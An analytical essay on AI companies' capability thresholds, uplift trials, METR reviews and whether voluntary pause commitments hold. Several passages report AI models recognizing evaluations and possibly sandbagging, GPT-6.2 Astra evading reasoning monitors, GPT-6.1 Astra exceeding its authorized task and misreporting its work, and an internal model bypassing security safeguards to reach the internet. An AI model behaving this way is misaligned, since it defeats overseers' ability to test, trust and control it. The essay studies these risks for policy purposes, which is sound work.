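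The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate programs that check what users ask and what the model answers, and block a narrow class of dangerous information. Anthropic designed them mainly against universal jailbreaks, tricks that repeatedly get past a model's defences and let someone extract a long series of instructions. It did not try to hide single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of sarin. It also ran a bug bounty programme to find jailbreaks, and planned to train new classifiers on artificial examples resembling the ones people found.

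Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. For example, it required two people to authorize access and began to limit how fast data could leave its secure computers. A model's weights are so large that copying them out at a low speed would take a thief a long time, which would give the company a chance to notice.

Anthropic could do all this at once because it had started before it needed to. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that the company began work when its newest model was Sonnet 3.7, expecting that a later model might need the protections. If it had waited for a clear test result before building classifiers, it would have had to delay Opus 4 or release it without them. The company kept the right to remove the safeguards if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

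### Other models near a threshold

OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 with ChatGPT Agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as having High capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

The doubts in 2026 extended to cyberattacks and automated research.

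| Model | Threshold | What the developer or evaluator could tell | What came later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Help with weapons for people with basic training | Anthropic could not rule it out | A laboratory trial that included the model was inconclusive |
| ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | High capability in biology | OpenAI had no definitive evidence either way | No public test has settled it |
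| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Automated AI research | METR's tests could not put an upper limit on its abilities | METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had passed an early-warning threshold |
| Astra, August 2026 | Critical capability in cyberattacks | OpenAI could not rule it out | OpenAI concluded 25 days later that Astra had reached the level |

Astra is the clearest case where acting on doubt proved right. A cyber capability is easier to confirm than a biological one, because testers can ask a model to break into a well-protected practice system and see whether it succeeds, while nobody can safely run the equivalent test for a biological weapon.

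### The zone of ambiguity

In February 2026, Anthropic admitted that its capability thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated." It described a "zone of ambiguity" for biology. Its models now passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results weren't a strong argument that it was high either.

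Quick tests are useful mainly while models fail them. Once a model answers the questions correctly, the developer has to find out whether people can do more with its help, which takes a much longer study. The uncertainty may last through several generations of models. Anthropic's Opus 4 reached this point in May 2025, and nine months later the company still had no clear answer for its newer models.

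Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade governments and other companies to act, but its own uncertainty left it with only a weak case. This was one of its reasons for rewriting its policy that month. Bank regulators, by contrast, can tell when a bank's capital has fallen below the legal minimum, although capital is often a late warning.

### What the laboratory trials add

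Uplift trials are the most direct way to resolve uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, but very few have been run in real laboratories. Hong and colleagues note that earlier public studies of hands-on laboratory work had ten or fewer participants or covered only short tasks. Their trial of 153 novices ran for 39 four-hour sessions. Staff gave participants goals but no instructions, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The judges did not know which participants had used AI.

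The trial included Opus 4 with its classifiers off, so it tested the model that had caused Anthropic's doubts, though about a month late. The answer depends on which of the trial's results one looks at.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2 percent | 6.6 percent |
| Grew human cells successfully | 68.8 percent | 55.3 percent |
| The same, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7 percent | 62.5 percent |
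| Steps, out of 22, at which this group had got further | 21 | 1 |

Only the third of these comparisons was statistically significant, and people who kept attending may differ from those who stopped. The group with AI also successfully grew cells about six days sooner. These results suggest that the models helped people start and make progress, but not that they helped people finish. Hong and colleagues had preregistered completion as their main outcome, but too few people finished to show whether the models affected it.

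Trials on computers are easier to run and have found much larger effects. In Zhang's study, AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to more than 17 percent. But it did not raise scores on a long virology task for which everyone received the key scientific paper. Novices with AI scored 0.534 and those without it 0.582, which Zhang calls statistically similar. AI probably helped on other tasks mainly by finding the right literature. If so, an attacker who already has the key paper would gain less from AI than the average result suggests.

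The laboratory trial was also slow compared with release schedules. One of its organizers, writing for METR (2026), says that companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The trial took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Its results appeared six months after the last session, and Rodriguez and colleagues published their study of the chat transcripts nine months after that.

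The organizer proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check what quick test scores mean. If models with a certain score gave novices no real help, the same score from a new model would be fairly reassuring. Finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money. The trial cost $1.9 million, which falls between the costs of two leading sets of biology questions, roughly $0.4 million and $2.9 million. The proposal works only where a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release, so it would not help with models whose weights have been published.

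That would help, but a new model that scores higher than any model in the last trial is the one most likely to have crossed the threshold, and the trial provides no direct evidence about it. Trials with novices also leave out the danger that AI could help teams of experts design new weapons. Such teams are harder to recruit, and success is harder to define when nobody has made the weapon before.

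### Why test results mislead

Developers can misread a threshold because the tests overstate a model's ability, because they understate it, or because nobody has defined the threshold clearly.

| Source of error | Usual effect | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Testers or users don't get the best from the model | It looks less capable | More time, better tools and training |
| The model has seen the answers in training | It looks more capable | New questions that nobody has published |
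| The model recognizes the test | It may look safer or less capable | Tests that resemble real use; training the model on the task to bring out hidden ability |
| Developers define thresholds differently | The same result leads to different decisions | Common definitions |

Poor use of the AI models is a plausible explanation for the laboratory trial's disappointing results, but the trial does not confirm it. Participants had four hours of training in using AI. Of those with access to the models, 40 percent never uploaded a photograph, though a picture of failing cells might have helped a model find the fault. But participants who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, were no more successful at growing cells.

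Professional testers also run out of time. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days that September and used five tasks to test whether AI was dramatically speeding up Anthropic's research. It warned that the work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

Memorized answers cause the opposite error, which new questions correct for a while. Tests of behaviour have a related problem. Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or just taught them to do well on the companies' tests. She thinks people are talking about auditing safety claims before anyone has settled how to measure the risk.

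### When a model recognizes the test

OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which reports the model's safety tests, described more signs that the model detected when OpenAI was evaluating it. Mowshowitz quotes the findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

A model that recognizes a test of its abilities could deliberately do badly, leading developers to think it is further below a threshold than it is. A model that recognizes a test of its behaviour could act well only while someone is watching. Even if a model does neither, test results lose value once it can tell that it is being tested, because its good behaviour is then weaker evidence of what it will do elsewhere.

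More testing doesn't fix this. Repeating a task averages out bad luck, but if a model recognizes all 1,000 runs as tests, the thousandth adds almost nothing to the first. Testers can look for remarks about being tested in the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but a model might recognize a test without writing this down. The system card also reports that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, so this check may be getting weaker too.

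Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognize evaluations more often than the company believes. Evidence from real use helps because a model has less reason to think it is being tested. But developers get most of that evidence after deployment, and dangerous situations seldom come up.

### One result, several thresholds

Even a perfect test would not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, because people define the threshold differently. Karnofsky's example is numerical, a success rate above 10 percent for novices with a model's help, while OpenAI asks whether the help would be meaningful and Anthropic asked whether it would be significant.

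The laboratory trial would not have set off Karnofsky's trigger, since only about 5 percent of the group with AI completed the core tasks, and they used harmless materials that someone else had supplied. Someone could argue from 21 of the 22 steps that the trial showed meaningful or significant help, or from the final results that it didn't. Two developers with equally capable models could therefore reach opposite decisions from the same evidence and both claim to have followed their policies.

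### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August report concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), this was an increase from "very low" in the previous report. The company also revised its earlier assessment of known chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in its classifiers. Activating a safeguard in time therefore doesn't guarantee that it works throughout.

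In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess, like Anthropic's, was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

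The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing, and METR says the company's comments changed none of its conclusions. A year earlier, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had also agreed that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 was low, partly because of the models' limited abilities.

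Reassurance based on a model's limited capability gets weaker as models improve, and it depends most on reading capability thresholds correctly. A developer could safely notice a new capability a few months late if good alignment or strong monitoring kept the risk low, but not if it was relying on the model being unable to cause harm.

It can be hard to tell in time whether a model has crossed the threshold for automated research. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved. METR could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities from those tasks alone. It judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on a little extra information from Anthropic and partly on the model's mistakes, such as focusing on the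 wrong measures of success. By August, according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best research tasks had also become too easy to show differences between its models.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If they had, the public learned of it from an outside reviewer almost four months later.

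METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, even though METR had far more access for this review than for the one in October. It also reports that Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers, so readers can't check how well that evidence supports METR's conclusions.

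In an earlier review, METR questioned the use of staff surveys to measure how much AI speeds up research, because people find it hard to estimate this accurately. METR (2026) added that research could accelerate substantially well before AI does all of it, so a threshold set at full automation would be reached too late. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

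METR (2026) says in its June progress report that periodically assessing a whole company is much more promising for risks from misalignment than testing a single model when it goes on sale. This makes sense because a company may use a model in its own research for weeks before selling it.

### Acting on doubt or waiting for proof

A developer whose model is in the zone of ambiguity can either act because it can't rule out the danger, or carry on until someone proves the danger is real. The laboratory trial shows how differently a developer would respond to the same evidence under each rule.

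Suppose a company will act only on a statistically significant rise in the share of novices who complete the core tasks. The trial found no such rise, so the company would do nothing. But a trial of that size would usually miss a doubling of the odds of success, and would miss a tripling about 27% of the time.

Now suppose the company acts unless the trial rules out that AI doubles the success rate. The plausible range for the success rate of the group with AI ran from about a quarter of the other group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. This range includes a doubling, so the company would act, even though the group with AI did slightly worse in the trial's main result.

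A bigger trial would bring the two rules closer together. At the success rates Hong and colleagues observed, a standard calculation suggests that researchers would need roughly 900 people for a 90 percent chance of detecting a doubling. That may be too many to supervise in a laboratory. Counting how many steps people complete, as well as whether they finish, gets more information from each person and may be more practical.

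The rules also give developers different incentives when they design tests. A company that has to act only on proof benefits from weak tests, because they seldom prove anything. If it has to act on doubt, a weak test leaves the doubt in place, and the company must produce better evidence before it can relax its precautions. This is a strong argument for acting on doubt when the company itself runs the tests.

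But doubt is a poor trigger without a limit. No test can completely rule out that a model might help someone somewhere, so a company could use the rule to justify anything. Once every new model sets off the trigger, it has become a permanent requirement for filters and security. That may be sensible, but the company should then defend it as a permanent requirement. A better rule would specify how much doubt is enough, for instance that the company will act unless a trial shows that a doubling of success is unlikely.

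The burden a response imposes matters more than the choice of rule. Opus 4's classifiers blocked a narrow class of answers, added moderate computing costs, and were easy to loosen, so acting on doubt was reasonable, even if the later trial makes it look somewhat less necessary. A long halt to development would be far more burdensome, so people who want stronger proof before a halt have a good case, as long as they accept lighter measures in the meantime.

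### Evidence that would change the choice

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and specialists what trial results would mean for the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Before the results came out, the median estimate was 0.3 percent. Of the 65 people who answered again afterward, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The new median was 0.2 percent.

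They also considered a future trial in which 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk then rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. Taken literally, that increase means at least 400 more expected deaths, or $4 billion more in expected damage, in a single year. This would easily justify a good filter and many more trials. The estimates are shaky, though. In the first survey, the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005 to 1 percent, a two-hundredfold difference.

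The forecasters expected only 7 percent of novices with AI to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. A repeat with current models would test this, and the result should change what developers do. If 25 percent succeeded, there would be little reason to wait for more proof before requiring strong safeguards. If the rate stayed near 5 percent in a much larger trial with well-trained participants, developers could reasonably loosen filters that block legitimate biology, while continuing to test whether the models help experts.

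Two kinds of evidence that are easier to gather would also help. Developers could publish how often their filters block harmless questions, which would show how much precautions taken under doubt hinder legitimate use. They could also record each case in which they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, and later report whether it had. OpenAI did this with Astra in less than a month. With several dozen such cases, people could estimate how often the doubt is justified. Most of the public cases are still unresolved.

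## Whether commitments hold when they become costly

Recognizing a threshold in time is useful only if the company then does what it promised. A company that promises to pause gives up nothing until a model reaches the threshold, which is also when the company has the most to gain by going ahead.

### Why a good promise can be a bad one to keep

Economists call this problem time inconsistency. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, gave the example of a government that doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain. It does best to announce that it will never protect houses there. But once the houses exist, protecting them is the better choice, so the government builds levees. People who expect this ignore the announcement and build.

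Suppose an AI company gains 10 from promising to pause if a certain condition is met, because the promise wins trust, attracts staff and reassures regulators. The condition has a 20 percent chance of being met, and pausing would then lose the company 40. That is an average loss of 8, so the promise is worth making. But by the time the condition is met, the company has already received most of the 10. If breaking its word would lose it only 15, it will do so rather than lose 40 by pausing. Anyone who can work this out beforehand has no reason to trust the promise.

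Openly breaking the promise is also the most embarrassing way to escape it. The company might lose only 5 by rewriting its policy a few months before the trigger is reached, since nobody could accuse it of a breach. It might lose nothing by deciding that an ambiguous test result falls short of the threshold. Someone who counts only broken promises will therefore overestimate how well commitments hold.

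A company with rivals loses more by pausing and achieves less, because another company may catch up and build the dangerous system anyway. It can respond by promising to pause only if its rivals do. This can work with a rival that would rather see everyone pause than everyone race, as long as each can see what the other is doing. It fails with a rival that thinks the danger is imaginary and would race anyway. The companies may also be unable to check on one another. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditional promises apply.

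### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's policy has the longest public record of any safety framework. The changes that most affected its promise to pause were these:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic would pause if its safeguards were not ready in time. It might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency," such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe |
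| October 2024 | It might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
| March 2025 | It no longer promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had developed models at the level below |
| February 2026 | Version 3.0 dropped the promise to pause and introduced risk reports and a public roadmap |
| April 2026 | Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
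| July 2026 | Complete risk reports would go to at least 200 employees instead of everyone with ordinary clearance. Anthropic would have to disclose any cuts to the public versions |

The 2024 escape clause was much easier to use than the 2023 one, because a careless competitor is far more likely than an imminent global catastrophe. But Anthropic promised that if it used the clause, it would invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate the risk. The July 2026 version was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2.

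Some earlier commitments held. In May 2025, Anthropic activated stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them, as its policy required. Anthropic credits the policy with pushing it to develop classifiers that block dangerous answers. It also says that it could implement those safeguards without help from other companies, so this case did not show what it would do if a commitment were much harder to keep.

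There were small lapses too. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that in the policy's first year it had finished one round of tests three days late. In some tests it had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and in one area it had not designed the tests to establish the promised sixfold buffer. It judged that these lapses had created minimal risk at most. Outsiders might never have learned of them if Anthropic had not published them, but the company responded partly by changing its rules. The new version of the policy removed the buffer and allowed six months between rounds instead of three, though rushed tests are a good reason to allow more time.

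### What replaced the pause

Anthropic gave several reasons for rewriting its policy in February 2026. Test results had been too ambiguous to persuade others to act, and the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. The most demanding safeguards also looked impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited RAND, which had judged its own highest security level, meant to stop the most capable government hackers, "currently not possible." Anthropic could have defined its future safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

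The timing of version 3.0 gives reason for suspicion. On February 10, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do all the work of an entry-level researcher, but wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult." If a model had crossed this threshold, the policy then in force would have required Anthropic to show how it had reduced the risks of misalignment to an acceptable level. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed that threshold in version 3.0 and kept a much higher one, a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

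The timing fits what time inconsistency would predict, but it doesn't prove a motive. Anthropic had promised a sabotage risk report for any model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6 although it had not declared the threshold crossed. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has also said he wanted the change much sooner.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals did. It turned protection against theft by governments into a recommendation for the whole industry. The company also kept a channel for staff to report violations anonymously, and it promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns. These measures matter because employees are among the few people who would know if the company broke its other commitments.

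Anthropic has to say in its risk reports whether its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. If it relies heavily on the comparison with rivals to justify going ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. It must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. A reader can learn from the report that Anthropic considers a risk high, but the report does not oblige the company to stop.

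The roadmap sets public goals, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments. One was to build an internal system that could match everything outsiders could find through its bug bounties when looking for ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters. In February, the company was only moderately confident of doing this by January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished on October 6, after comparing an automated system with bounties that ran from April to September. This suggests that a public deadline can help get useful work done. But Anthropic chose the goal and judged its own success, and missing the deadline would not have stopped a release.

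### Whether the promise was ever binding

Karnofsky wanted these policies to make companies work harder on safeguards and to give regulators tested practices to adopt. He argues that a voluntary pause was never their main purpose. He thinks the policies can achieve these aims as long as falling short would embarrass a company. He regrets that the first version gave such a strong impression of a promise to pause unilaterally.

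Karnofsky's practical argument starts with timing, because Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. He saw no way to secure the company's models against governments by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down almost as much. He expects that if Anthropic did this alone, it would look alarmist and its competitors could raise money and recruit more easily. He also thinks some rivals would treat the pause as an opportunity, so a promise to match them would not restrain them.

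Karnofsky accepts that a unilateral pause might be right in some future situation, but he doubts that anyone can describe that situation well enough in advance to promise a pause. If he is right, the problem extends well beyond Anthropic, because if-then commitments depend on people being able to specify the right condition beforehand. Such commitments could still work for filters and security, where a mistake is tolerable, but they would be much less suitable for a long halt.

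Critics replied that Anthropic employees had repeatedly told them the policy bound the company, and that people had made career decisions because of it. The critics had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the pause. They argued that a company hasn't made a promise if it can rewrite it whenever keeping it becomes inconvenient. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what to whom. Another defender pointed out that the policy had clearly stated when Anthropic would pause. But Anthropic's board could change those conditions, so stating them clearly didn't guarantee that they would last.

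Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI disliked the rewrite at first but became more positive as they studied it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, so they preferred that it change its commitment openly rather than back out when the time came. Using the escape clause would also have tempted Anthropic to argue that its model added little risk even if it added a lot.

They still had serious concerns. A company that reports a high risk will cause less alarm than one that breaks a promise to pause, and other developers might copy the weaker promise without the new reports. Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards, which it could lower if rivals were careless. For future risks, it now starts with weaker ones, which it will raise if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead. When nobody knows what rivals are doing, the default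 has therefore shifted from caution to going ahead.

### The reward for not declaring a threshold crossed

One argument for the rewrite is that strict consequences can bias the assessment that triggers them. If crossing a threshold would force a company to pause, its staff have a strong reason to find that the model has not crossed it, and unclear test results make that finding easier to justify. A company can reduce this temptation by making the consequences milder, as Anthropic did, or by letting someone else decide whether the model has crossed the threshold.

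Events in November 2026 partly support the argument. In a prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic amended the prospectus on November 10 to say it had determined that it had met the threshold. It based this determination on the progress it expected, not on what its current models had done. In a document dated November 9, it had concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest model did not meet the threshold.

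Under the old policy, people generally understood a threshold this high to require either security against government-backed thieves or a pause. Under the new one, Anthropic's own plan at this threshold is to carry out ambitious security research, keep and analyze records of all its critical AI development, assess its models' alignment and publish its findings for outside review. Declaring the threshold met now had much milder consequences for Anthropic, so the declaration fits the theory that milder consequences lead to franker assessments. But securities law could also explain the declaration, because a company that conceals an important risk from investors may be liable for their losses. Five days before the declaration, METR had also published its view that models from July might already have crossed the early-warning threshold.

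Anthropic's conditional promises to delay depend on whether the company has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the threshold, and on what its competitors have. The declaration concerned Anthropic's overall rate of progress, so it doesn't settle whether those promises now apply.

### Decisions to hold back a model

Companies sometimes give up a commercial opportunity for safety. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had been expected to launch it in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests. The tests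 covered whether the model stayed within its authorized task and how it reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

OpenAI's withdrawal of the model weeks before its launch, with rivals close behind, is evidence that safety tests can change a decision, but it is weaker evidence that an if-then commitment can. The capability thresholds in OpenAI's 2025 framework cover biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement, and neither of the failed tests measured any of these. Outsiders could not have used the thresholds to predict the decision, or to accuse OpenAI of crossing one if it had released the model. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because customers have little use for an AI agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

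Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. OpenAI was responding to an incident, whereas Anthropic described its own six-week delay in November as a precaution.

Anthropic may extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. These people could have been improving its products, so Anthropic is giving up product work as well as waiting six weeks. Yet its shares rose by about 7 percent when the market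 opened after the announcement. Other news may have contributed, but investors evidently did not see the delay as a serious threat to the business.

Both companies slowed down because their leaders thought it wise. A commitment matters most when those leaders change their minds or are replaced. The closest public case to a commitment taking effect is OpenAI's partial pause in August over the cyber capabilities of an earlier Astra model. But OpenAI was still revising its rules at the time, which gave it considerable control over how long the pause would last.

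### Audits of earlier pledges

Sixteen companies accepted eight voluntary commitments from the White House in 2023 and 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked these commitments by scoring each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on it.

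A company may get a low score despite keeping its promise, if it has good security that it prefers not to describe in public. But outsiders then have to take its word, which is the problem an audit should solve. Most of these pledges also required fairly little sacrifice, so even a high score would be weak evidence that a company would keep pledges that required more.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. About 20 had made this promise by the deadline. By GovAI's count in March 2026, only 12 companies, including Anthropic, had adopted such a framework. Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft on time and promised a final version within three months, but took about six. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria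 drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores, which measure the quality of the frameworks but not whether companies follow them, ranged from 8 to 35 percent.

The companies in Seoul also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Anthropic was one of them, but its own policy has contained no unconditional promise of that kind since February 2026. An audit of this pledge would have very few cases to examine, because no company has publicly admitted that one of its models exceeded the company's limit for acceptable risk. Such an admission is unlikely because companies set the limit and judge the risk themselves.

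### What law adds

A law can penalize a company for breaking a promise and apply the same rule to its rivals. So far, legislators have mostly required companies to publish plans and report problems. They have been much more reluctant to say when a company must stop.

| Measure | What companies must publish or report | When they must stop | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A safety framework, which they must follow; test results; serious incidents | Only where their own framework requires it | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
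| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Much the same | Amendments removed a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| European Union's code of practice | A framework and safety reports for regulators | If they find the risk unacceptable under criteria they set themselves | Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act behind the code allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |
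| White House Accord, September 2026 | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | No legal duty | Voluntary |

SB 53 lets the state's attorney general enforce a company's published framework. A company can't legally ignore its plan in secret or make materially misleading statements about following it. But it may change the plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer could therefore promise a pause, drop the promise as it approached the threshold, and stay within the law. The law may even discourage ambitious promises, because a company that makes them risks penalties if it breaks them.

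Companies can also keep their boldest promises out of the documents they write for regulators. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and deals with laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so a reader has to consult those to learn what the state can enforce. The fines are also small. A $1 million penalty would hardly affect a company that had just raised $81 billion from its stock market listing, as Anthropic had according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

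The European code comes closest to a duty to stop. A company that signs it agrees to continue developing or selling a model only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable. Regulators can question that judgment, which makes the duty stronger than a promise on a company's website. But the company sets the criteria, so it may have the same incentive to find that the risk falls just below the threshold. In November, Amodei proposed that the United States go further with a law blocking the training or release of models that reach certain thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security. The law would apply to every frontier developer, which would reduce the problem of careless rivals, at least within one country.

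The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Donald Trump on September 29, has firmer dates than most voluntary pledges. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Outsiders will be able to see whether the companies meet the first deadline, but they can't judge whether the appointments make any difference without knowing what the auditors may examine and publish.

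Legislators can also postpone commitments that become costly. The European Union's duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start applying on August 2, 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on July 27 postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. The delay did not cancel the duties, and it had a practical justification because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. Changing a law takes public votes, so a legislature can't abandon its commitments as easily as a board of directors can. But companies that expect another postponement have less reason to prepare.

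### Signs that a commitment binds

The best evidence that a commitment holds would be a company pausing because a published trigger was met, even though its leaders wanted to continue and a rival was close behind. The company would also have to stay paused until it met conditions it had written down beforehand. If it could have changed the trigger or the conditions the week before, the pause would show good judgment but not that the commitment had constrained the company.

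Before such a case arises, people can ask whether breaking the promise would hurt the company more than keeping it, and who decides whether the trigger has been met. A rule that policy changes don't apply to models already in testing would remove the easiest way out. It would also help if outside reviewers could reach an unfavourable conclusion without losing their access. METR has part of this protection. Anthropic could redact its review of how far AI was speeding up the company's research, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the missing material.

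Anthropic's decision in January could provide a modest test. If the company publishes the security and alignment goals it must meet before it resumes pretraining, and lets outside evaluators judge whether it has met them, people can see what happens if it misses one. If it announces only that it is satisfied, people will know how long the delay lasted but not whether anything besides the company's own judgment could have extended it.
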